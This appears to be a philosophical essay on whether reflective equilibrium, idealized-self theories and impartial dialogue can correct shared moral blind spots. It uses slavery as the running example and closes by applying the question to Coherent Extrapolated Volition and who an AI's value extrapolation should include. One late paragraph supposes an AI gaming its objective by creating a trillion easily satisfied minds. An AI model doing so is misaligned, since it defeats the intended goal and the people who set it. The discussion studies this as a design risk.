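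A correct argument does not always persuade the person who hears it, though. McPherson recalls losing money as a teenager over the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. A friend clearly explained the right answer and, when McPherson refused to accept it, goaded him into a bet. McPherson suspects that a bad rule could survive into a wide equilibrium in the same way, because the person who holds it hears the case against it and is not persuaded.

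To rule out circular support, Daniels adds that a background theory must rest on judgments other than the ones it is supposed to back up. Suppose the planter's neighbour believes that some peoples are born to serve, and her only reason is that slavery would otherwise be unjust. Under this rule, her theory gives slavery no extra support, because it already assumes that slavery is just.

The rule is less useful if nearly everyone shares the blind spot. A theologian might find permission for slavery in scripture, an economist might count enslaved people as capital, and a physician might report that enslaved people feel less pain. None of them takes the neighbour's judgment as a premise, so their theories count as independent support. But all three grew up with the same opinion, and it may have shaped what they looked for. Better evidence could refute the physician, but if the neighbour's view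 of slavery is a basic value, she can accept the correction without changing her view.

Beisbart and Brun think that critics underestimate how much the wide method can change. They want the final theory to be simple and broad as well as consistent. Their only limit on revision is that it must not change the subject. For instance, a theory on which promises have no force would not be a theory of promises.

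A preference for simple theories does give the neighbour some reason to revise her principle. Its boundary is awkward, since she has to decide how it applies to the children of a planter and a woman he owns. American slave codes settled this with a cruel but definite rule that a child inherited the mother's status. The same preference could also lead her to a worse view, because the principle that nobody has a claim to anything is simpler than either abolition or slavery.

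Millgram gives a better reason to doubt that many real people could reach the third step. In his experience, most positions, including his own, turn out to be incoherent when someone questions them on their own terms. They last because people avoid such questioning, as Euthyphro did when he left Socrates, saying he was late for an appointment. An ideal reflector would not avoid it, so the neighbour's outlook might well collapse if she kept questioning it. She would then have to rebuild it by giving up either slavery or whatever belief had clashed with it.

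The philosopher Michael DePaul defends a radical version of the method that lets people abandon their starting judgments altogether, as someone might after reading Marx or Nietzsche. But being allowed to do this doesn't settle whether the neighbour should, and some of the views she could adopt instead would make her worse.

### "No alternative"

T. M. Scanlon replies that critics have no better method to offer. He says reflective equilibrium already includes every reasonable argument, including those for other methods, and amounts to the truism that people should assess all views on their merits. The critics do seem to need something like reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun point out that Singer relies on what he calls rational intuitions, and that Stich and Nisbett find it "completely obvious" that the gambler's rule is invalid.

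McPherson answers that there are alternatives to reflective equilibrium. Someone might hold, for example, that certain judgments deserve trust and others do not, whatever the person making them thinks. Scanlon says that his method is incompatible with the view that only a select group of judgments deserves initial trust, so he must think that this view is a rival. And even if people could not avoid reflective equilibrium, it might still be unreliable, just as an irresistible habit of thought can be unjustified.

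Much also depends on what "merits" means. If assessing arguments on their merits means assessing them correctly, the killer has not followed the method, and Kelly and McGrath's third step fails. But any method would escape the objection if it included an instruction to get the answer right. If the phrase instead means assessing arguments as well as she can by her own standards, she may have done so.

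Some defenders would accept this and deny the fifth step instead. They say the killer's view is in a sense reasonable, at least for her. McPherson considers a milder case, a woman named Hapless who is convinced that suffering does not matter if it happens on a future Tuesday. She could make her beliefs more informed and coherent by her own standards, or she could switch, for no reason that makes sense to her, to the view that suffering always matters. The switch would be an improvement, but she would see it as an alarming conversion, and there is something rational about refusing it.

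McPherson replies that, by this standard, someone who trusts his moral judgments most when they are unstable and biased would be rational to avoid reflective equilibrium altogether. He also thinks of ethics as a shared inquiry, like science, where researchers may ignore a crank however consistent the crank is. Beisbart and Brun are closer to Hapless's defenders, because they allow that a belief can be justified for one person even when other people know it to be false. The neighbour's belief may be justified in this way, which would make her less to blame, but the woman next door is still enslaved.

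### When the order of adjustments matters

The argument about the killer assumes that each person's reflection has one endpoint. Daniel Bonevac, in 2004, and McPherson both argue that the endpoint can depend on the order in which a person hears the arguments, as it did for the woman judging lies. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders. McPherson thinks it very plausible that these orders would not all lead to a single moral theory, or even to a group of similar ones. In that case there may be no fact about what someone would believe after ideal reflection, only facts about what she would believe after hearing the arguments in a particular order.

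This could help correct a blind spot or help preserve it. Suppose the neighbour first reads about European sailors whom North African raiders captured and sold. She concludes that seizing a person by force never gives anyone a right to own him. When she later reads a defence of property, she wonders how the planters got theirs. Had she read the defence of property first, she might have decided that long-settled ownership is sacred, and then thought of the raiders as criminals whose title was too new. Both sequences are sensible, but only the first gives her a way to correct her blind spot.

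Beisbart and Brun separate two reasons why order matters. The first is that people don't have time to try every order, which is a problem for every theory of justification. The second would remain even for an ideal reasoner who could try them all, because sometimes two results are equally good, or each is better in some respects, as with Bohmian mechanics and the GRW theory, which are rival attempts to solve the measurement problem in quantum physics. Nobody thinks physicists need a new theory of justification because of this, so Beisbart and Brun see no special problem for ethics. McPherson makes a related point, that formal rules for updating beliefs usually have other serious faults if they avoid order effects.

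This is a good defence of reflective equilibrium as an account of justified belief. It is less reassuring about the neighbour, because an ideal reasoner who has explored every order still has to rank the results. Beisbart and Brun would rank them by criteria such as coherence, support from background theories, and simplicity. In a slaveholding society, an orderly defence of property may fit most of what people believe better than abolition does, so the reasoner could reach abolition and still rank it lower.

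Disagreement might ordinarily help. If someone else has reached a different equilibrium, Scanlon thinks this is a reason to look at the judgments she started from. But when nearly everyone shares a blind spot, the neighbour may never meet anyone she takes seriously who disagrees.

Millgram suggests treating equilibrium as a warning. When all of a person's views fit together, she should start adopting alien and critical views as her own, perhaps tentatively, to see what they disturb. This deals with a shared blind spot better than the other replies do, because she does not have to wait for a conflict to appear. Millgram builds on a proposal by Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji, who argue that people can take in deep criticism when it comes from a critic they trust. But she still chooses which alien views to try. The neighbour might trust a visiting French atheist enough to spend a year seeing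 the world his way, and never think of asking the woman who works in the planter's kitchen.

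## The view that there is no single idealized self to consult

The planter's neighbour would not have to choose her own critics if there were one critic she had to listen to. Many philosophers have thought that this critic is the neighbour herself with all the facts, and that what is good for her is whatever that better-informed self would want for her. Opponents of this view reply that many different versions of her could claim to be that self.

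### The better-informed adviser

People's wishes often change when they learn something, and usually for the better. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney. Several philosophers have based definitions of a person's good on such cases, but they differ over what she needs besides the facts. In what Richard Brandt called *cognitive psychotherapy*, a person vividly and repeatedly pictures every relevant fact, relying only on logic and the science of her day. Brandt thought that whatever she still desires afterwards is rational to desire, and that "good" should mean "rational to desire". David Lewis asked what she would want herself to want if she could imagine each option as fully as possible.

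Peter Railton asked what a person's informed self would want her to want in her actual position. The pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author, who compared theories like his with CEV in 2013, explain why he can't just ask what the informed self wants for itself. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but her informed self already knows and has no wish to look it up. So the informed self has to act as her adviser.

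Roderick Firth's *ideal observer*, from 1952, is impartial as well as fully informed, and he is the same for everybody, so Firth could use the observer's reactions to define right and wrong. An ideal adviser, by contrast, keeps the character of the person he advises, so the planter's adviser is an improved planter.

In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the general view *idealizing subjectivism*. It holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealization. The "because" separates this view from moral realism, which holds that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks. A realist can agree that a perfectly informed planter would condemn slavery, but he will say that the planter would be noticing something that was already true. The idealizing subjectivist thinks the planter's informed attitude makes it true for the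 planter.

### What it takes to know a life

Brandt's therapy assumes that there is one way to picture the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected that there are many, and that a person's desires may depend on which one she uses. The planter can picture the sale of a child as an entry in his accounts or as ten minutes in the yard with the mother. The scene in the yard is more vivid, but vividness can't decide which picture he should use, because he could picture his own bankruptcy just as vividly. Brandt can't tell him to dwell on whichever picture shows the sale for what it is, because the therapy was supposed to be free of value judgments.

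Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that no adviser could get full information about the lives a person could lead. Some lives have to be lived before anyone can judge them, and living one can prevent a person from finding out what another is like. A woman who has commanded a ship for twenty years can't then experience what it is like to have lived contentedly in one village all her life. Sobel thought the best an adviser could do was live each life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But someone who suddenly remembers them all no longer sees any of the lives as she did while living it. She might go mad, or she might see her ordinary self as people see a future with severe brain damage, and advise that self to die. Outlooks also change with age, so the adviser at thirty and the adviser at sixty may disagree.

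Some of these objections are less damaging than they look. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument, traces much of the trouble to the demand that the adviser never make a mistake, which hardly any moral theory could meet. crazy88 and the co-author add that CEV only has to estimate what people value, and an imperfect estimate can still be useful. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade. No single version then has to live every life and forget it. Someone still has to choose which versions take part, though, and if most possible paths end in madness, most versions chosen at random will be mad.

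Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a different worry. In some choices, such as between a religious life and a secular one, each path would turn the chooser into a different person with different loves and aversions. Fully informing someone about such paths changes her too, and Rosati doubts that the resulting person has any authority over the original. Rosati also objects that full information theories identify a person with her present motives, when she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that ideals can count among the motives. That seems right, but the idealized adviser must then also settle conflicts between a person's ideals and her other motives.

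### Why idealize at all

David Enoch asked in 2005 why a subjectivist should want an improved self. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out Enoch's argument before answering it. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the watch is supposed to match the time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to change the battery. Subjectivists think that a person's desires make things good for her, so Enoch asks why they would correct those desires.

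Defenders of idealizing could say that it gives more plausible verdicts, but Enoch wants a reason other than its agreement with what people already accept. They could also say that people who are unsure what to value try to inform themselves. Enoch answers that people do this because they think there is something to find out. He grants that a subjectivist who aims to revise ordinary thinking about value, rather than describe it, is in a better position.

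Sobel's simpler answer is that a desire should be for the thing as it really is. Someone testing which ice cream she likes best will clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, in case the first one tastes of toothpaste. She wants to find out what eating each flavour is like for her, and she can do this without supposing that one flavour is best in itself. Enoch was not satisfied and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

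Sobel's answer seems good enough for the poisoned glass and for the planter who has false beliefs about the people he owns. But it works for ice cream partly because palates can recover between flavors, and Sobel's own 1994 paper is about why people have trouble recovering from the experience of one life before sampling another.

### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith explains why people are harder to idealize than machines by comparing people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its program. Engineers could make Clippy far cleverer and check that the slot hadn't changed, though they would hardly need to, since they could learn what Clippy values by reading the slot. People have a tangle of desires, habits and opinions instead. Idealizers hope that reflection will turn this tangle into something like the contents of the slot, but they have nothing to hold fixed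 while the person gets cleverer and nothing to check the outcome against.

A blow to the head might also turn someone's tangled values into a definite set, so idealizers have to say which changes are improvements. Some cases are easy. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but he doesn't know it is a simple robot and would stop caring if he did. Harriet's case is harder. She wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't want that, and learning more facts won't resolve the conflict. Her kinder wish takes priority only if someone decides that desires about one's own desires outrank the rest.

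Carlsmith takes "full information" literally and imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him his ideal world, in which tiny mirror-like machines bounce patterns of light to compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Either galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or he has gone badly wrong, and a subjectivist has no independent truth that would settle which.

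The problem also comes up with ordinary books. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this can predict that reading it will make her an egoist, but she still has to decide whether her later self will be wiser or just brainwashed.

### The same two years in two orders

Carlsmith also suspects that a person who learned everything would end up with different values depending on what she learned first. The planter's niece Catherine is twenty and doesn't know what to do with her life. She will spend one year teaching poor girls at a convent and one year keeping books in a merchant's counting-house. Suppose her outlook lies on a scale from −10, where making her own way matters most, to +10, where giving herself to others matters most. She starts at 0. Within 3 points of 0, she judges each place on its own terms, so the convent moves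 her up 5 points and the counting-house moves her down 5. Further out, she judges a new place by the outlook she already has, and a place that clashes with it moves her 2 points further from 0.

If Catherine goes to the convent first, she reaches 5. She then meets merchants who would let a debtor's children go hungry, and ends the second year at 7. If she goes to the merchant first, she reaches −5. The nuns then look to her like clever women who have handed their lives to a bishop, and she ends the second year at −7. In either case, she moves another point in the same direction each time she thinks back over the two years, until she reaches the end of the scale and stays there.

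Both Catherines have spent a year in the convent and a year in the counting-house, but in opposite orders. Neither has a false belief about either place, and each can explain the other as someone who went to the wrong place first, when she was too young to see through it. Even an ideal reasoner has to judge the second year by something, so she cannot keep her outlook from colouring it. If she forgets the first year before starting the second, she learns what each place is like to a newcomer and runs into Sobel's problem when the memories come back.

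It would take experiments to show how many real people resemble Catherine. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers a woman in a less comfortable position, who knows that she will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she doesn't. Neither woman gets a stable standard from her later selves, since Catherine's each recommend the life they have and this woman's each recommend the other one.

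### Who chooses the order

To work out which order is better, Catherine needs a standard. Carlsmith considers three places she could look for one.

The facts won't help her decide, because both Catherines know them. If partial knowledge couldn't determine what she should want for its own sake, complete knowledge won't either. Carlsmith also doubts that being fully informed is enough to give a self authority. Someone could in principle start with an ant and build up a mind that knows everything, but nobody would think its opinions settle what ants should value.

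She could look to her present attitudes. Suppose her family brought her up to believe that a girl should have religion before she has money. Then she goes to the convent first. If they had told her that a girl should know the world before she renounces it, she would have gone to the merchant first. Either way, one unexamined opinion determines what happens to all her others, and she has no way to find out whether it was a mistake. Some people's present attitudes would be worse guides than hers. A man might prefer a way of reflecting that stops early and keeps him ignorant, and it is natural to object that he wouldn't want that if he had thought about it more.

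Catherine could ask which order she would choose after ideal reflection, but the Catherine who went to the convent first recommends the convent first, and the one who went to the merchant first recommends the merchant first. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. Yudkowsky's provision for letting CEV rewrite itself starts from a first version for the same reason. Approving of one's own history is also too easy a test to pass, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could be brainwashed into approving of the brainwashing too.

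Adding supervisors does not end the regress. Suppose Catherine's values are whatever ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years, with ten more copies checking every step. Why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? The checkers can make mistakes too, so they need checkers of their own. Wherever she stops, she stops because it seems good enough to her, and that judgment comes from the values she started with.

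One reader of the essay suggested going in small steps, each approved by the version of the self before it. A person might begin by getting some sleep, then remove whatever emergency is distracting her, then give herself more time. This is sensible and could lead to a lot of improvement. The reader expected it to be less useful once the obvious problems were gone, since Catherine can be well rested and in no hurry and still not know where to go first.

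### Choosing whom to listen to

Carlsmith thinks that even if Catherine found the right procedure, she would still have to decide what to do. Suppose that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has it. If she asks what she should do, the answer is circular, because she should do whatever she would do, and she would do whatever she should. Carlsmith calls this outlook passive. A realist can try to match her choices to a standard outside herself, but Catherine would be trying to match another version of herself who was trying to do the same.

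Carlsmith concludes that people partly have to choose which of their hypothetical selves to treat as authorities, and to what extent. A friend of his was upset at the thought that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to defer to that self. Even if he would become Voldemort under certain conditions, he still decides what to do about it. Carlsmith likes to imagine a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see what his actions really do to people. He would trust this ghost a good deal, but if it made copies of itself, founded a civilization and became stranger and stranger, he would trust it less, while still wishing it well. He does not claim to have worked all this out, and he admits that he can't fully explain how a choice not guided by any standard would differ from an arbitrary one.

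This is a reasonable way to treat a galaxy-sized stranger, but it is more worrying when the person choosing has a blind spot. If the planter sends out a ghost and it comes back an abolitionist, he can dismiss it just as the friend dismissed Voldemort. A second reader argued that the surer someone is of his values, the more he stands to lose by handing them over to a procedure, and that he can reasonably stick to cautious procedures that leave his firm convictions alone. A kind man would be wise to take that advice, but the planter, judging by his own values, would be wise to take it too.

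### Living with several endpoints

People may not need a single ideal self. Carlsmith points out that his possible selves may disagree about a great deal and still all refuse to torture cats, in which case torturing cats would be a mistake for him. One response is to keep only what all these selves share. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* is happy to leave the rest unsettled. If some informed selves prefer one life and some prefer another, the two lives may be incomparable, much as there is no exact number of hairs that makes a man not bald.

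Both Catherines are against cheating and beating children, and this response would keep those views. But enslaved women do the washing at the convent and at the merchant's house, and neither Catherine has ever questioned it. Since they agree, the response would keep their acceptance of slavery too. That acceptance may even seem unusually secure, because two women who differ about almost everything share it. If the list of experiences were longer, and one of twenty possible Catherines had come to think slavery wrong, the response would discard her view because the others don't share it.

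Averaging does no better. The average of +10 and −10 is 0, which is where Catherine was before she had learned anything, and neither of her later selves would want the half-and-half life that follows from it. If all twenty Catherines accept slavery, their average view is that slavery is acceptable. If one objects, she has a twentieth of the weight in the average and would lose a vote nineteen to one. Weighting each self by the strength of her convictions would help the objector, but it would help a fanatic just as much.

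One philosopher considered a more elaborate version in 2022, in which a person's ideal selves rank her options and the option with the most points wins. He expected moderate options to do well, which would count against an abolitionist's view in 1800. He thought voting theorists could solve the technical problems, but he rejected the proposal because the selves who voted for the winning option could have had incompatible reasons, so an actual person might feel no pull towards it.

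He prefers to accept several endpoints as permissible and let the actual person choose among them, as someone might appoint a trustee to manage her affairs. He admits that some of the options can be alarming. A keen environmentalist's ideal selves might include a marine biologist, a green investor and an eco-terrorist, all of whom could be fully informed and consistent.

Of the three responses, only this one would let Catherine follow the one self in twenty who objects to slavery. But it does not require her to, and that self would have to appeal to her while she still saw nothing wrong with enslaved women doing her laundry. If all twenty selves accept slavery, she can choose any of them, and an idealizing subjectivist would have to say that, relative to Catherine, there is nothing wrong with enslaving the women. He could add that it is bad relative to the women, whose own idealized selves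 would presumably object, but this gives Catherine a reason to stop only if some version of her would care what they think.

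## The view that affected outsiders must be heard

Some philosophers argue that reflection goes wrong when a group consults only itself. They say that however well the group reasons, it cannot find the errors its members share, because each member checks the error against the same upbringing that produced it. Catherine, for example, could consult every possible version of herself and still never speak to the women who wash her sheets. On this view, the group has to listen to what outsiders say.

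### Smith's distant spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith wrote that people can judge their own conduct only from a distance, by trying to see their motives as an impartial spectator would. Asking the neighbours is a poor substitute if they have the same habits. Smith's example was ancient Athens, where parents left unwanted newborns outdoors to die. He supposed that the custom began among people too poor to feed a child, and he was ready to forgive them. Richer generations kept it up for convenience. By then it seemed so ordinary that even Plato and Aristotle approved of it.

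Athens had some of the best philosophical conversation in the ancient world, so a lack of argument can hardly explain why Athenians accepted the abandonment of newborns. They lacked the company of people who found the practice strange. Such people existed elsewhere. The Greek geographer Strabo later reported, as a curiosity, that the Egyptians raised every child born to them.

Smith's spectator is imaginary, though, and an Athenian who imagines a fair-minded stranger will probably give him Athenian opinions. Some readers of Smith conclude that the spectator mostly repeats the norms a person grew up with. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen wants us to listen to actual people from distant places as well. Sen has presented his own account of impartiality as Smith's since 2002, as Bréban and Gilardone (2020) recount.

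An Egyptian traveller could have told the Athenians that infanticide was unnecessary, but the custom did not harm him. The infants it killed could not speak. An enslaved woman who works in the planter's kitchen, whom this report calls Hannah, differs from both because slavery ruins her life and she can say so.

### Open and closed impartiality

Sen calls impartiality *closed* when a group judges fairly among its own members but hears nobody else, and *open* when the group must also consider how its practices look to outsiders. His main example of closed impartiality is Rawls's original position, which he describes in *Justice across Borders* as a hypothetical state of "primordial equality". The parties choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or religion, so none of them can favour himself.

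The veil of ignorance works well against slavery if the enslaved are among the people behind it. Suppose a colony has 100 people. Slavery gives each of 60 free people a life worth 8 and each of 40 enslaved people a life worth 0, while abolition would give everyone a life worth 6. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 can expect 4.8 from slavery and 6 from abolition, so she chooses abolition. Rawls's own rule, which is to choose the option whose worst position is best, gives the same answer because 6 is better than 0. But if only the 60 free colonists are behind the veil, each gets 8 from slavery and 6 from abolition, so they choose slavery even though they reason just as well.

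Sen calls this fault *exclusionary neglect*, the omission of people whose lives the group's decisions change. He also objects to *procedural parochialism*. The veil hides each person's private interests, but it does not remove a prejudice that all the parties share. If all 60 free colonists think that some people are born to serve, they can go on thinking it without knowing their own places in society.

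Sen's remaining objection about membership is that a closed group may have no fixed members. Riley, in *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice*, traces it to a problem of Derek Parfit's. Suppose the colonists are choosing an inheritance law. If the eldest son inherits everything, his brothers marry late, and if the sons inherit equal shares, they marry early and have different children. Who belongs to the society then depends on the law its members are supposed to choose. Rawls can reply that his parties all belong to one living generation. This fixes the membership, but it leaves the unborn represented only by their ancestors.

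Rawls has defenders on the other charges too. Valentini argues that Sen misdescribes what Rawls was trying to do. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality (2025)* argues that we should judge the original position together with the rest of the theory, including reflective equilibrium and public reason (the practice of justifying political decisions with reasons other citizens could accept). Both let people bring in outside voices. This is a fair defence of Rawls, but reflective equilibrium only allows the planter's neighbour to consult Hannah, without requiring it.

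Rawls also proposed a second original position for relations between peoples. Sen thinks that this still sorts everyone into nations first, even though people have dealings and loyalties that cross borders. In *The Boundaries of Justice*, he sides with David Hume, who expected the boundaries of justice to grow as societies had more to do with one another. He contrasts this with Thomas Hobbes's view that justice depends on a common sovereign, a view Thomas Nagel finds hard to resist. Hannah and the planter already have a common sovereign, but that would be little comfort to her.

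A weakness of open impartiality is that Sen asks people only to examine outside views, not to follow them. A planter could read every abolitionist pamphlet from London, consider each carefully, and reject them all.

### From a hearing to an agreement

In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), Jürgen Habermas argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept, as participants in a real argument, the consequences of people generally following it. Anyone able to speak may join the argument, challenge any claim, and express any wish or need, and nobody may silence them with threats. Habermas thought a philosopher could not conduct this argument in his head, because he would misdescribe other people's interests and they would not be there to correct him.

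Slavery fails this test as soon as Hannah rejects it, but abolition affects the planter, and he rejects that. If both refusals count, neither arrangement is valid, and in practice the colony keeps slavery. Habermas would answer that only the better argument should move the participants, and that the planter's wish to keep his income gives Hannah no reason to agree. This reply works against a planter who is merely greedy. But a planter who sincerely believes that only his own kind has a claim to liberty is offering a principle, and he and Hannah cannot accept each other's principles.

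Philip Kitcher breaks this deadlock by requiring participants to care enough about one another to look for an outcome they can all tolerate. The ideal conversation he describes in *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021) includes the perspectives of everyone a practice affects, and nobody in it relies on false factual beliefs. In his view, people invented morality to repair failures of sympathy among those who had to live together, and moral progress consists in solving more of these problems, not in discovering moral truths that already existed.

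The planter cannot veto abolition in Kitcher's conversation, because participants must look for an outcome the others can tolerate, and someone who hears Hannah refuse and still insists on his own way is not doing that. But the planter's blind spot is that he doesn't care whether she can tolerate the outcome, so Kitcher's description of the conversation assumes that the blind spot has already been corrected. Kitcher can reply that the requirement is not arbitrary, since it follows from what morality is for. The planter could accept that account of morality's purpose and say that morality has served it very well among planters.

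Nobody can hold a conversation of this kind, in which everybody is present and nobody is mistaken. Kitcher wants societies to approximate it by investigating the complaints of people they have excluded. That is more useful to Hannah than an imaginary conversation, because if the planter's neighbour imagines the conversation, she also makes up what Hannah says in it.

### What idealizing assumptions hide

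Charles Mills thought the imagining itself was often to blame. In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), he accepted that every theory has to leave things out, but he objected to theories that add flattering falsehoods, such as the idea that society is made up of equals who cooperate for mutual advantage and mostly obey just rules.

An assumption of this kind can hide slavery even if nobody defends it. Suppose a philosopher assumes, for simplicity, that his society is a fair scheme of cooperation among free people, and works out principles for sharing the benefits. Nobody in this imagined society has ever owned anybody, so he has no reason to ask what owners owe to the people they owned, or to those people's grandchildren. When he applies his principles to the real colony, he has nothing to say about its largest injustice. Someone in Hannah's position would be much less likely to make that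 assumption.

Rawls held that people need a picture of a just society before they can tell what to do about an unjust one. Mills replied that the picture may give no guidance about injustices the theorist has assumed away, and that people with comfortable lives rarely notice what it leaves out. In later work, Mills kept the veil of ignorance but let the parties behind it know that their society may have a history of racial domination and that they may turn out to be among its victims, so they want principles for repairing the damage.

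CEV raises a similar question because it extrapolates people as if they had "grown up farther together". If the AI predicts how Hannah and the planter would develop while he owns her, it may predict that she would spend her life being cautious and he would spend his giving orders. If it predicts how they would develop as equals, it assumes abolition to find out whether they would want it. Assuming equality seems better, but that is a moral choice the programmers would have to make before the AI extrapolated anyone.

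### Witnesses, critics and voters

People who say that outsiders "must be heard" may want them to be witnesses, critics or voters. Hannah is a *witness* when she supplies facts. The planter tells his guests that mothers on his estate soon forget the children he sells, and she can tell him how many years she has counted her daughter's birthdays. She is a *critic* when she disputes his standards. The planter owns his son by an enslaved woman, and Hannah can ask him why the boy is not one of his own kind. She has a *vote* when her refusal affects the outcome whether or not she has convinced him.

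Hannah's testimony can correct the planter's ignorance but not his basic values. She can do more by criticizing his views, because she has a reason to look for the weak points that his friends have a reason to leave alone. She may also supply an idea that his circle has never needed. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes how women in the 1970s compared their experiences at work and settled on the term "sexual harassment", which gave them a way to complain about behavior their bosses had called flirting. But a critic still needs her hearer to accept some premise. How often real hearers do so is an empirical question, and the evidence includes Elizabeth Anderson's study of abolition and the experiments on perspective.

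Sen draws a related distinction in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) between including people because they are entitled to a say and including them because they may see something the group has missed. Hannah qualifies on both grounds, but the Egyptian in Athens qualifies only on the second, and leaving him out of an Athenian election would not seem unfair.

Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium face the same choice about what to ask of other people. Baderin, in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* (2017), asks separately who supplies judgments about cases, who supplies principles, and who reconciles them. For Norman Daniels and T. M. Scanlon, the philosopher does all three. For their book on disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed people about both cases and theories and revised their own theory in response. Baderin thinks this asks too much of the public.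 She would take only the judgments about cases from ordinary people, because philosophers tend to see cases in the light of their own principles. The philosopher would still supply the principles and reconcile them with the judgments.

Baderin's proposal treats outsiders somewhat like witnesses, and it would help a philosopher whose theory had distorted her view of a case. But it would do little to correct a shared blind spot. A survey of respectable colonists in 1800 would have confirmed the neighbour's view of slavery. If the survey had included Hannah, the neighbour would still have been the one to decide how to judge her answers.

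Whether a vote helps outsiders depends on how many of them there are, though it does not depend on the neighbour in this way. In the 1860 census, about 57 percent of people in South Carolina and about 13 percent of people in the United States were enslaved. If every person had had one vote, enslaved people could have abolished slavery in South Carolina, but in the country as a whole they would have needed allies or a rule that gave more weight to people with more at stake.

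### Who belongs in the extrapolation base

CEV requires a decision about who gets a vote before the AI extrapolates anything, and it gives votes only to living humans. Yudkowsky thought in 2004 that later generations might regard keeping chimpanzees in cages as a crime. He still wanted to start with humans and let the majority of extrapolated humans decide whether to make chimpanzees citizens.

Arbital gives several reasons for leaving other mammals out. If it is right to care about them, extrapolated humans will find that out and act on it, whereas including them at the start might make a mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might also want appalling things, such as to rule as emperors over other suffering animals. And people who want to protect animals can bargain for that protection, like any other minority.

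The Arbital entry acknowledges that the arguments about permanent mistakes and appalling wishes prove too much, because they would equally allow the project's contributors to extrapolate only themselves. So its case rests mostly on fairness among those who could object. Animals do not sponsor the project and will not start a fight over it, and "everyone now alive" is an obvious line for people to settle on without haggling. The dead are left out for the same reason, since they cannot complain either (the entry's example is the physicist Leo Szilard).

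Arbital does include small children and uncontacted tribes, who cannot complain either, mainly because ignoring powerless living people would make the programmers jerks. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, replied in 2023 that ignoring powerless animals would be just as unfair, and that leaving out powerless humans would not always have felt wrong. A project in 1800 could have left Hannah out without shocking anyone who mattered to it. Its members could have sincerely said that if she deserved a vote, their extrapolated selves would give her one.

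Moret proposes that the base include every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. He compares CEV with a version that extrapolates only men's values. After enough ideal reflection, men might come to care about women's interests as much as their own. Nobody would accept that version on this hope alone, since women would be harmed if it failed. Moret thinks the same reasoning applies to animals and to any digital minds that can suffer. He thinks the hope is weaker for them, because people care more about those who resemble them and have already built factory farms just for the taste of animal products.

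He also expects failure to do more harm. People who settle other planets might take wild animals with them, and most wild animals may have lives with more suffering than happiness. A civilization might run vast numbers of simulated minds for research or entertainment. Digital minds would be easy to copy. Both they and wild animals could keep suffering without anyone holding them captive, and they might be unable to tell anyone about it.

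Under Moret's rule, the AI acts at each moment on the extrapolated wishes of those who exist at that moment, so new minds join the base only once they exist. If the AI instead served everyone who would exist after it acted, it could cheat by creating minds that are easy to please. For example, it could create a trillion minds that want only for a certain light to stay on. They would outnumber humans by more than a hundred to one, and the AI could satisfy nearly everyone by keeping the light on. Moret expects the current members to foresee what kinds of minds they are creating, but a majority might also be tempted to use that foresight to create minds that would side with it.

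In the comments on *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret explained that he deliberately left the case for caring about animals to other writers. He is addressing people who already think animals matter and trust extrapolated humans to protect them. His argument will not persuade anyone who thinks animals do not matter, and that belief is the error the larger base is supposed to guard against.

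Yudkowsky's strongest reply is that people should be able to change the starting point later. A human base can vote to admit chimpanzees. A base of all sentient beings, most of them insects if insects are sentient, would be very unlikely to vote to expel most of its members, so nobody could undo the mistake if including them was one. By this test the human base is safer, provided that humans would vote to admit others if that were right. They might not. Planters in 1800 could have freed the people they owned at any time, but this did not protect Hannah.

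According to Arbital, extrapolated humans would probably protect animals. Its reasoning is that few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so few would bargain hard against protecting them. In the discussion around *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures*, one participant suspects that some people's extrapolated wishes would include keeping parts of the Earth natural, or living a pastoral life among unmodified animals. Such people would bear animals no ill will, but they would want predation to continue. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, Dickens (2026) writes that a decade ago he was reasonably confident that extrapolated human values would include concern for every sentient being, but that he no longer knows what to think.

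Moret argues that if people could successfully implement either version, they would have very strong reasons to choose the one with the larger base. He does not claim that anyone should try to build it. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to detect their suffering, while an AI that did not care about them would have less reason to create them. Pressing for the larger base might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

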